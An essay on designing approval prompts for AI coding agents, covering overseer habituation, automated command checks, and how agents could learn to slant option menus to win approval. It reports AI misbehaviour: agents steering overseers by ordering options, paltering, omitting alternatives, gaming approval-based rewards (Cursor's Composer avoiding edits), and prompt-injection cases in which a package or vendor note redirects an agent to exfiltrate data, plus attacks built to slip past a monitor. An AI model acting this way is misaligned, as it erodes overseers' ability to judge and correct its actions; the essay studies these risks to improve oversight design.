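Radiologists learn what cancer looks like by reading mammograms for years, but overseers who answer approval prompts for months may mostly learn that prompts are harmless. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens when people see the same thing repeatedly.

In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation with brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. Over three weeks, people became much less likely to heed permission warnings. Compliance fell more slowly and remained high among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that slight changes in appearance led people to pay attention to warnings and heed them 20% more of the time.

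Getting used to ordinary notifications can also weaken people's response to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this effect, two of them in the field. Making warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduced the effect. A coding agent, however, typically asks about listing files and deleting them in the same box with the same buttons.

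Some users stop reading permission prompts altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but the finding is consistent with the broad approval rules that many Claude Code users have set up.

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

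Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, that would account for some of the decline.

Habituation also can't explain most of the failures, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have found the commands hard to read, or assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who had to decide every time rejected 60% of the actions that exceeded their instructions, perhaps because such requests were common and involved everyday tasks.

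The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study instead of their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The test covered only one product, and the company that ran it was arguing for automatic review.

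### An automated check

Anthropic ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate stayed about the same however long the session had lasted. Anthropic also reported how many commands only the check or only the tester blocked, so the full comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
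| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second safeguard would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They rejected only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they rarely caught what it missed. People might do better if they saw only a few difficult requests, but this test can't show that because everyone also had to answer the routine ones.

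A company needs to know how often a check blocks safe commands, as well as how many dangerous ones it catches. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. He also points out that the check missed 11% of the commands, and worries about attacks in which every command looks normal. For example, a software package might tell the agent that before running a test, it should download some files with a program that secretly steals data.

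Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in the check by designing attacks to get past it. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo made the attacks difficult to catch, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the check fails in ordinary use.

### AI models that choose from a list

The 89% does not show that an AI could replace the human overseer in choosing among options. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that people had already played for small payments. Players chose among baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to look inside first.

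In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did. Accepting it was often sensible, because the default was the basket with the most prizes. People's average score rose from about 161 points to 175 when a default was offered.

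People and models differed more clearly in how they responded to suggestions. When the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed one of its better features, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. When the suggestion came after a first choice, two of the models took it less often than people did, so models aren't always easier to sway.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models as agents in an online shop. Each looked at two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. When the products had the same rating and price, viewing order significantly affected the choices of 13 models, mostly in favor of the product they saw second. Among 30 people who made 50 choices each, order made a difference of only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

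These two results aren't directly comparable, because the people chose only between products whose ratings and prices could differ. With those products, order significantly affected 4 of the 17 models. The table shows how many percentage points a product gained from being seen first. Parentheses mark results that could be due to chance.

| | Ratings and prices could differ | Same rating and price |
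|---|---|---|
| People | (+4.0) | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | (−5.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9.2) | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−2.0) | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved somewhat like voters in the ballot studies. Order affected its choices a lot when it had no better reason to pick a product, but hardly at all otherwise. People might also have shown a larger order effect with evenly matched products. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, nearly always chose the first product, regardless of the ratings and prices.

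Models from 2026 are still easy to sway. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI agents shop for groceries. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. Half reasoned at length before acting, and the other half had reasoning turned off. The study was designed so that the expected result would be 50% if presentation had no effect.

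| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning reduced the influence of the default but slightly increased the influence of other customers' opinions. These effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, which essentially eliminated its default effect.

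Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in Ingendahl's original experiment. But the agents weren't told which groceries the user liked, and keeping a preselected brand of pasta does no harm, so the result shows what models do when they have little reason to prefer either option. Stronger models have come out since and may behave differently.

A company might prefer to review thousands of requests with a faster, cheaper kind of AI that picks an option without writing any text. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) repeated the shopping experiment with three models of this kind. All three responded to the nudges, and more strongly to the preselected product than to the social cue.

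Small changes in the setup can also affect how much a model resists. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that whether a model follows a default depends on the wording of the choice and the software around it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study modeled partly on Dratsch's, found that how far AI agents gave in to false medical findings depended on the stated source. A model that resists a "(Recommended)" label on one approval screen could therefore follow it on another.

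### Why checking a command is different

Anthropic's check evaluates one command at a time for whether it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It doesn't choose from a list of options, so there is no first option, middle option or decoy to bias it.

In the migration example, a rule might forbid switching off the checks on a customer database. A control that enforced this rule would examine the command when the agent tried to run it, so the result wouldn't depend on whether the retry had been first or third on the menu, or the sixth step of an eleven-step plan.

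Cherep, Ma and colleagues found something similar when they gave six of their shopping agents an explicit preference. After reading that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the agents almost stopped responding to such recommendations. A clear criterion gave the models something other than presentation to go by, but it could also make them too rigid, because the stated preference tended to override everything else.

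Strict rules can have the same drawback in permission checks. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that answer permission requests on phones. When instructed to work out whether each permission was strictly necessary, the agents almost stopped granting the riskier ones. But they also granted far fewer of the lowest-risk permissions, so some of the improvement came from refusing more permissions overall.

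A biased menu could still influence an automated check indirectly. Auto mode, for example, considers whether an action matches what the user wants, although it should block a few actions even if the user requests them. If an overseer picks "retry with checks off" because it was listed first and marked as recommended, the check may treat that choice as evidence that the user wants the checks off. A rule that applies regardless of the user's choice would avoid this, but it would also block the retry in the rare cases when it was the right decision.

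The check also can't determine which safe action is best. Rolling back, patching the records and calling an engineer might all pass, so someone still has to choose between them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Automatic review can therefore spare overseers many routine prompts but still leave them to choose between several acceptable options, where presentation has the most influence.

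## Could an AI learn to arrange menus so that its preferred option wins?

An AI could, in principle, learn to arrange menus in its favor without intending to. An agent that writes the menu can influence the result even if the overseer compares every option carefully, and training on approvals could reward it for doing so. Experiments from 2026 show that language models can steer people's choices when told to. The evidence that they learn to do this from approvals alone is much weaker.

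### The power of the only offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending. A school board, for example, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to an amount that the law usually specifies. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter. Voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because nobody else will propose it. The setter can therefore ask for the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

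An approval prompt with a single proposal works the same way, but with only one voter. Suppose the migration agent can load anywhere from 0% to 100% of the customer records tonight, starting with the cleanest. The run stopped at 20%, so doing nothing leaves the database there. The overseer wants to load 50%. The agent prefers 90%, only in the sense that its training or instructions favor getting more done.

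Doing nothing gives a result of 20. If the overseer cares only about how far the result is from 50, they prefer anything between 20 and 80, so the agent does best by offering just under 80. The overseer is right to approve an offer of 79, because it is closer to 50 than 20 is, but it is barely better for them than doing nothing. Reading the offer more carefully wouldn't help, because the overseer hasn't made a mistake.

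If v is what the overseer wants, q is the result of doing nothing (with q below v), and a is what the agent wants (above v), the agent's best offer is:

offer = the smaller of a and 2v − q

With the numbers above, 2v − q is 100 − 20, or 80. In the next table, one condition changes at a time, and a tie counts as an approval, as in Romer and Rosenthal.

| Condition | Offers the overseer would accept | Result |
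|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing yields 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| Doing nothing yields 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| Doing nothing yields 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| Overseer can amend the offer freely | Only 50 | 50 |
| Amending takes effort worth 10 points | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| A colleague adds an option of 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |

The worse it is to do nothing, the more of what it wants the agent can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that a government agency may therefore welcome a rule that cuts its budget to zero unless legislators renew it. In their model, the setter can't change the fallback. But an agent that asks for approval halfway through moving a database has made doing nothing worse than it was at the start. An agent could also exaggerate how bad doing nothing would be, which would have the same effect on an overseer who relies on its description.

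If the overseer can amend the options without effort, the agent loses its advantage completely. In practice, the overseer has to type the amendment and know that loading 50% is possible. If the effort bothers them as much as missing their goal by 10 percentage points, they will accept anything up to 60%.

A colleague's option helps because the overseer can then compare the agent's offer with something better than doing nothing. If the agent doesn't know about the colleague's 45 and still offers 80, the overseer picks 45. But whoever proposes the second option has to want something different from what the agent wants. Another copy of the same model would probably also favor 90, and would have no reason to offer less than 80. Romer and Rosenthal left open what would happen if rivals competed to set the agenda.

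### When the agent doesn't know what the overseer wants

In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. It assumes, for example, that the setter knows exactly what voters will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden dropped that assumption and found that an unsure proposer may do better by offering a menu.

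To see why, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance the overseer wants 30 and a 40% chance they want 50. An overseer who wants 30 accepts nothing above 40. The agent could offer 80 and risk a refusal, offer 40, which either overseer would accept, or offer a choice between 40 and 60. Given that choice, an overseer who wants 30 would pick 40. One who wants 50 would like both options equally, so assume they pick 60.

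| What the agent offers | Average result if 60% want 30 | Average result if 20% want 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 only | 44 | 68 |
| 40 only | 40 | 40 |
| 40 or 60 | 48 | 56 |

The agent gains from offering a choice when a refusal is likely, and from making one bold offer when it isn't. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that the proposer offers less choice when the two sides are more likely to agree. Under some conditions, the proposer's best menu includes everything between the fallback and its own ideal, and the approver often gets exactly what they want.

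This suggests that being hard to predict gives an overseer some protection. But an agent that has seen months of one employee's approvals could estimate that employee's limits much better than it could on the first night.

A setter can gain even more from repeated proposals when a group votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that under broad conditions a setter with enough rounds gets its favorite outcome, even from voters who anticipate its strategy. The proof relies on the setter finding a different majority for each change, so it doesn't carry over to one overseer with settled preferences. The result could matter for a committee that votes on an agent's plan one amendment at a time.

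### How training could produce the same pattern

The setter in these models has a goal and a strategy, but an agent might come to behave similarly through training alone. The agent's menus vary from one request to the next, and some arrangements win more approvals than others. If the company treats approvals as reward, the score that training is designed to raise, those arrangements become more common whether or not the approved actions were good.

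Much of this is well established. Many experiments show that presentation changes what people choose, and at least one company uses approvals as reward in a live product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

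0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training with a more complicated version of this reward produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In the invented split-ballot experiment, overseers approved the migration agent's "retry with checks off" option 42% of the time when it was first and 30% when it was third. Under the same formula, the agent would earn an expected reward of 0.17 for listing it first and 0.05 for listing it third. The action is the same in both positions, and the formula has no term for damage to the database. Cursor's suggestions aren't menus, so this shows only what such a reward would encourage if a company used it for menus.

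Whether the agent learns to arrange menus also depends on what counts as approval. If the agent earns the reward whenever the overseer picks any option, it gains nothing by putting a particular one first. If it earns the reward only when the overseer picks the recommended option, it can gain by recommending better actions or by making the alternatives look worse.

Rewarding approval alone also wouldn't push the agent toward 80 in the earlier example, because the offer most likely to win approval is 50. The agent would also need a reward for getting work done. Companies often evaluate agents on both task completion and how often users disapprove, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). An agent trained on both measures would do best by getting as much done as the overseer will tolerate, which is the setter's strategy.

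### What training on approval has changed so far

In 2024, researchers were already training models on users' or evaluators' approval to see what else would change. Newer results show that presentation can change along with content. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, a heart emoji users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for these reactions received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Its tone became bubblier, and too much of this training led to repetitive sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" These sign-offs tell the user nothing useful, so the training clearly rewarded presentation.

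*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. After training, over 80% of answers got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a test involving products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). An agent could palter on a menu by truthfully writing that the retry "finishes by 3 a.m." without mentioning the faulty records.

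The closest case to an AI learning to arrange menus comes from Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' responses into reward and can release an updated model every five hours. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less. Nobody had told Composer to avoid edits this way, so training can produce an unintended habit in how an agent consults people, though this habit concerned when to ask rather than how to arrange the options.

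Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak oversight could make such habits worse. An alert overseer may study a plan and withhold approval, but a tired one may accept any explanation that reads smoothly. If the company counts both approvals as success, training favors confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make the next overseer less likely to look closely, and that overseer's approvals go back into training. This can happen without developers intending it if the reward measures approval when the company's real goal is well-checked actions.

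Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop but don't measure it. Each step is plausible, but companies can prevent it. GitHub, for example, trained its edit-suggestion model against a grader that judged the quality of the suggestions. Cursor also tracks whether its agent's edits remain in the code, which is harder to improve through presentation than the immediate approval rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose a model that games its reward, because they are trying to get work done and notice when it fails. This check probably works for broken code but would work less well for a biased menu, because people rarely notice that the arrangement of options has influenced them.

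### AI systems that steer people's choices

Advertising provides the best evidence on how strongly an AI can steer people through presentation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

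| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot placed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Position had a small effect and wording a large one. When the chatbot tried to persuade with neither labels nor concealment, only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias. The warning and labels did not significantly change what people chose.

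The chatbots praised sponsored books and played down the rest. Adding caveats to the other books was the strongest predictor of success, followed by describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the difference. But the setter model also predicts that making the alternatives look worse helps. An agent could bias an approval menu toward the retry by attaching a warning to every other action, even if it listed all four in a neutral order.

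Those chatbots were told to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) only suggested that the model favor certain airlines and left the decision to it. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models rarely lied about the flights, but some left out prices that would have made the sponsored flight look bad, and some usually didn't mention the sponsorship.

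An agent can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before it writes the menu. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated this with 40 shopping cases and no human participants. One model asked about the shopper's priorities, and a second model that didn't know about the sponsor recommended a product based on the answer. In one example, sponsored headphones were more comfortable than their rival and had equal battery life. When the first model asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more, shoppers who cared most about the rival's main strength couldn't say so.

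When Li told the questioning model to ask one-sided questions like this, the share of sponsored picks rose from 40% to 70%. Telling it only that the platform benefited from the sponsored product did not change the share. The test was tiny and used invented preferences, but the null result counts against the idea that any hint of an incentive makes a model steer choices.

Users can sometimes undo the steering. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short request to the user's message removed the preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones, in all twelve models tested. This resembles the free amendment in the setter model, because the user could change what the AI offered.

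Models may also favor some options when no advertiser has asked them to. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI-related options first in ranked advice across several fields. The rankings alone don't show what caused this pattern or whether it is wrong.

### Honest help or a learned habit?

Putting the recommended option first often helps users, and some toolmakers tell their models to do it. So a model that always lists its recommended option first is not evidence that it learned to do so from training on approvals.

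An agent can slant a menu without being dishonest. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a school superintendent who asks for too much money may sincerely believe that the schools need it. Asking how the arrangement affects bad recommendations is more useful than asking whether the agent meant well.

The best evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for approvals and the other for results that engineers had verified. Neither would have instructions about order or labels. Both would then write menus for the same failures, with known right answers, and overseers would see one version at random. These invented figures show why the approval rate alone wouldn't settle the question:

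| | Before training | Learned better advice | Learned better selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Approved when right | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Approved when wrong | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All recommendations approved | 78% | 81.5% | 92% |
| Wrong recommendations approved, as a share of all decisions | 10% | 5% | 16% |

Approvals rise in both cases. They rise more for the model that learned to promote its preferred option, and only that model gets more of its wrong recommendations approved. To attribute the extra approvals to the arrangement, researchers would also have to show people the same actions in a neutral layout and find that the extra approvals disappeared.

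They would also need a list of possible actions written by people who hadn't seen the agent's menus. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) warns that existing quality measures mostly catch false statements and miss omitted alternatives. If the approval-trained model stopped listing "pause and call an engineer" while the other model kept it, a check for false statements would not detect the omission.

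Mitchell and colleagues propose watching whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. Shorter, more confident menus late in a shift would be a warning sign, but the agent could also be trying to make the choice easier for a tired overseer. An agent trying to help should still sound unsure when its recommendation is doubtful, while one that had learned to win approvals might sound just as confident about bad recommendations.

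## How should an approval menu be designed?

A good approval menu appears rarely, has no option preselected, and shows what will happen if nobody answers. For actions that are serious and hard to undo, overseers should also be asked to say what they would do before they see the agent's recommendation. Each rule has drawbacks, and only some are based on experiments in which people judged an AI's proposals.

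| Rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask less often | Tests with AI agents |
| Show what the action would do | One small test with AI agents |
| Preselect nothing | Choice experiments and prescribing systems |
| Don't let the agent choose the order | Surveys and elections |
| Show the recommendation second | Tests with AI advice, with mixed results |
| State what happens if nobody answers | Product failures, no experiments |
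| Offer a way to reject, amend or see more options | Surveys and theory |
| Separate risky decisions from trivial ones | Surveys and one small test with coding agents |
| Ask for a written reason when the stakes are high | One test with AI suggestions |

### Fewer requests

In Anthropic's test, people who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, so unnecessary requests probably weaken the necessary ones.

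Designers usually reduce approval requests by sorting actions into tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three. The agent carries out routine actions, such as reading a file, without asking. It notifies the user about medium-risk ones, such as saving a draft email, and waits for approval before anything high-risk, irreversible or expensive. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientific computing, in which agents can read logs freely but have to ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. This seems to match what people want. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students wanted no interruptions while an agent searched their files, but they wanted to see and confirm an email before it went out.

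Sorting actions into categories can go wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a simulated user banned a category, the model let through 14% of the tools in it and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%.

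Fewer prompts may not save much time either, at least at first. Including the time they spent writing rules, the rule-writers in Yan's study spent only about 13 seconds less than people who decided every time, a difference that could be due to chance. The same rules would probably save more time over months of use.

Each request a company removes is one less chance to catch a mistake. The loss may be small where an automated check takes over, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the company's automated check missed. The danger is greater if the system learns from approvals which requests to drop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests this approach for web searches, where it does little harm. But an overseer who approves everything by reflex would teach such a system to stop asking about anything. The company should set the tiers itself, based on what each action could damage.

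### What the screen should show

A prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the overseer needs to know. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which earlier steps make a harmless-looking action harmful. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the file contains more than the totals.

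One study tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in order. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, plus a statement above the buttons that connected the relevant ones. In one example involving invoices, overseers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They still had to decide whether that was allowed.

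| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Connected consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Connecting the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the third, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

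The fuller screens took more time and effort, and people approved slightly fewer safe requests. These drawbacks matter because harmful requests are usually much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and people approve each kind at the rates in the table. Replacing the brief description with the fourth screen would stop about three more harmful actions, but overseers would also reject about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours on the reviews. That could be worthwhile for requests involving customer records but not for requests to list files.

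A wrong summary can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues based their summaries on a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor behind the summaries flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. The researchers recommend linking each statement in a summary to the recorded events that support it, but they haven't tested whether people catch false summaries.

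The monitor was also allowed to block actions directly. One agent then took unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 runs with malicious content, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. An overseer may therefore be most useful for cases the monitor can't settle.

The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers don't say they assigned people to screens at random. The experiment is better evidence for showing overseers the history of an action than for any particular layout.

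### Preselection

The evidence against preselecting an option comes mainly from experiments on ordinary choices and from prescribing systems, where changing the default changed what doctors ordered. Leaving every option unselected adds about one keystroke for the overseer.

Leaving every option unselected at the start is harder in a text terminal, where the cursor has to start somewhere and pressing Enter approves whatever it is on. A developer can start the cursor on a line that does nothing, or give each action its own letter that the overseer must press to approve it.

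The strongest argument for preselecting an option is that a default can protect people, as when a hospital preselects a safe dose. That argument works if one option is the safest in nearly every case and the company chose it in advance, but it doesn't justify preselecting whatever the agent prefers at the time.

### Fixed or random order

Randomizing the order spreads the advantage of being listed first equally among the options, but it doesn't make anyone read further down the list. The hurried overseer in the earlier list-reading model would approve "retry with checks off" 25% of the time on a shuffled menu, but only 12% of the time if it were always last. If the company already knows that the retry is the riskiest action, always putting it last works better than shuffling.

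Shuffling also slows people who use the same menu often, because they can't learn where each option is. An employee who has pressed 2 for "roll back" every night for a month may press it again out of habit when 2 means something else. Giving each action a permanent letter, such as R for "roll back", reduces this risk even if the order changes.

For a menu that people see regularly, it is probably best for the application to set a fixed order, from the easiest action to undo to the hardest. Randomizing the order makes more sense for unfamiliar menus with no natural order, or when the company wants to measure the effect of position.

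A fixed order replaces the agent's bias with the company's, and overseers may also take the first option as a recommendation. With a heading such as "easiest to undo first", they at least know what the order means. All of this is extrapolated from surveys and elections, and a menu that a voice assistant reads aloud might need the opposite order.

### Before or after the overseer decides

AI output can influence how people interpret what they read next. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced people more when they read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. People often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. An agent's account of the failed migration might similarly affect how an overseer interprets the error log.

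Showing the recommendation later can reduce this influence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw its advice immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if it was delayed.

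However, overall performance was about the same, and the delayed advice still misled many people. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who received it found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having people record their own answers before seeing an AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds, but took no longer overall. Those who saw the advice immediately were slightly more accurate, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists.

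The best evidence against delaying a recommendation comes from a trial with 70 physicians. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some physicians consulted a version of GPT-4 from the start and others only after answering by themselves. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test most like choosing an action from a menu, the first group scored 8.9 points higher.

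The trial also suggested that an overseer's opinion can influence the AI's. The AI had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts indicated that it didn't always do so. An agent should therefore record its recommendation before it sees what the overseer wrote. Otherwise, it may agree only because it has seen the overseer's opinion.

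Other results are also inconclusive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three designs meant to make people think harder failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) compared immediate advice, delayed advice, and explanations without advice among 202 people predicting diabetes. Delayed advice influenced the most reflective people more when it agreed with their first answer than when it contradicted it. The researchers modeled how each kind of advice changed people's choices but didn't report which timing produced better decisions.

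Deciding first may still help overseers who know when they are right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% when most confident. This came from an unplanned analysis of 27 people, and confidence isn't always a sign of knowledge. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing an AI's answer, but it leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first estimate.

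Whether to delay showing the agent's recommendation depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the recommendation is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions, and showing it later helps overseers reject another 16% of those 50. That prevents eight wrongful approvals. But if overseers also reject an extra 0.84% of the 950 correct recommendations, the delay causes about eight wrongful rejections. If approving a bad action does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the delay is worthwhile as long as overseers wrongly reject less than about 8.4% more of the correct recommendations.

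One possible compromise is to give the overseer relevant facts without advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending police to mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead, people's decisions remained unbiased. A migration agent could likewise report that 200 records break the new rules, without labeling an option "(Recommended)". However, the overseer would then lose the agent's overall judgment, which is a drawback if the agent is usually right.

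Delaying the recommendation is best reserved for serious decisions in which the overseer is likely to know something the agent doesn't. For most other requests, a clearly labeled one at the start saves time.

### When nobody answers

The menu should show what will happen, and when, if the overseer doesn't answer. "If nobody answers by 2:30 a.m., the job will stay paused and the system will call the engineer" is clearer than an unexplained countdown. This recommendation is based on problems with timers in coding agents, because no experiment seems to have compared such notices.

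An application can wait for an answer without running all night, because Anthropic's tools let it save a paused session, shut down, and resume when somebody responds. If waiting would do harm, someone at the company could decide before the run starts that the system will roll back at 5 a.m. if it can't reach anyone.

It also helps to ask at a point where stopping is safe, such as before the agent moves any records.

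### A way off the list

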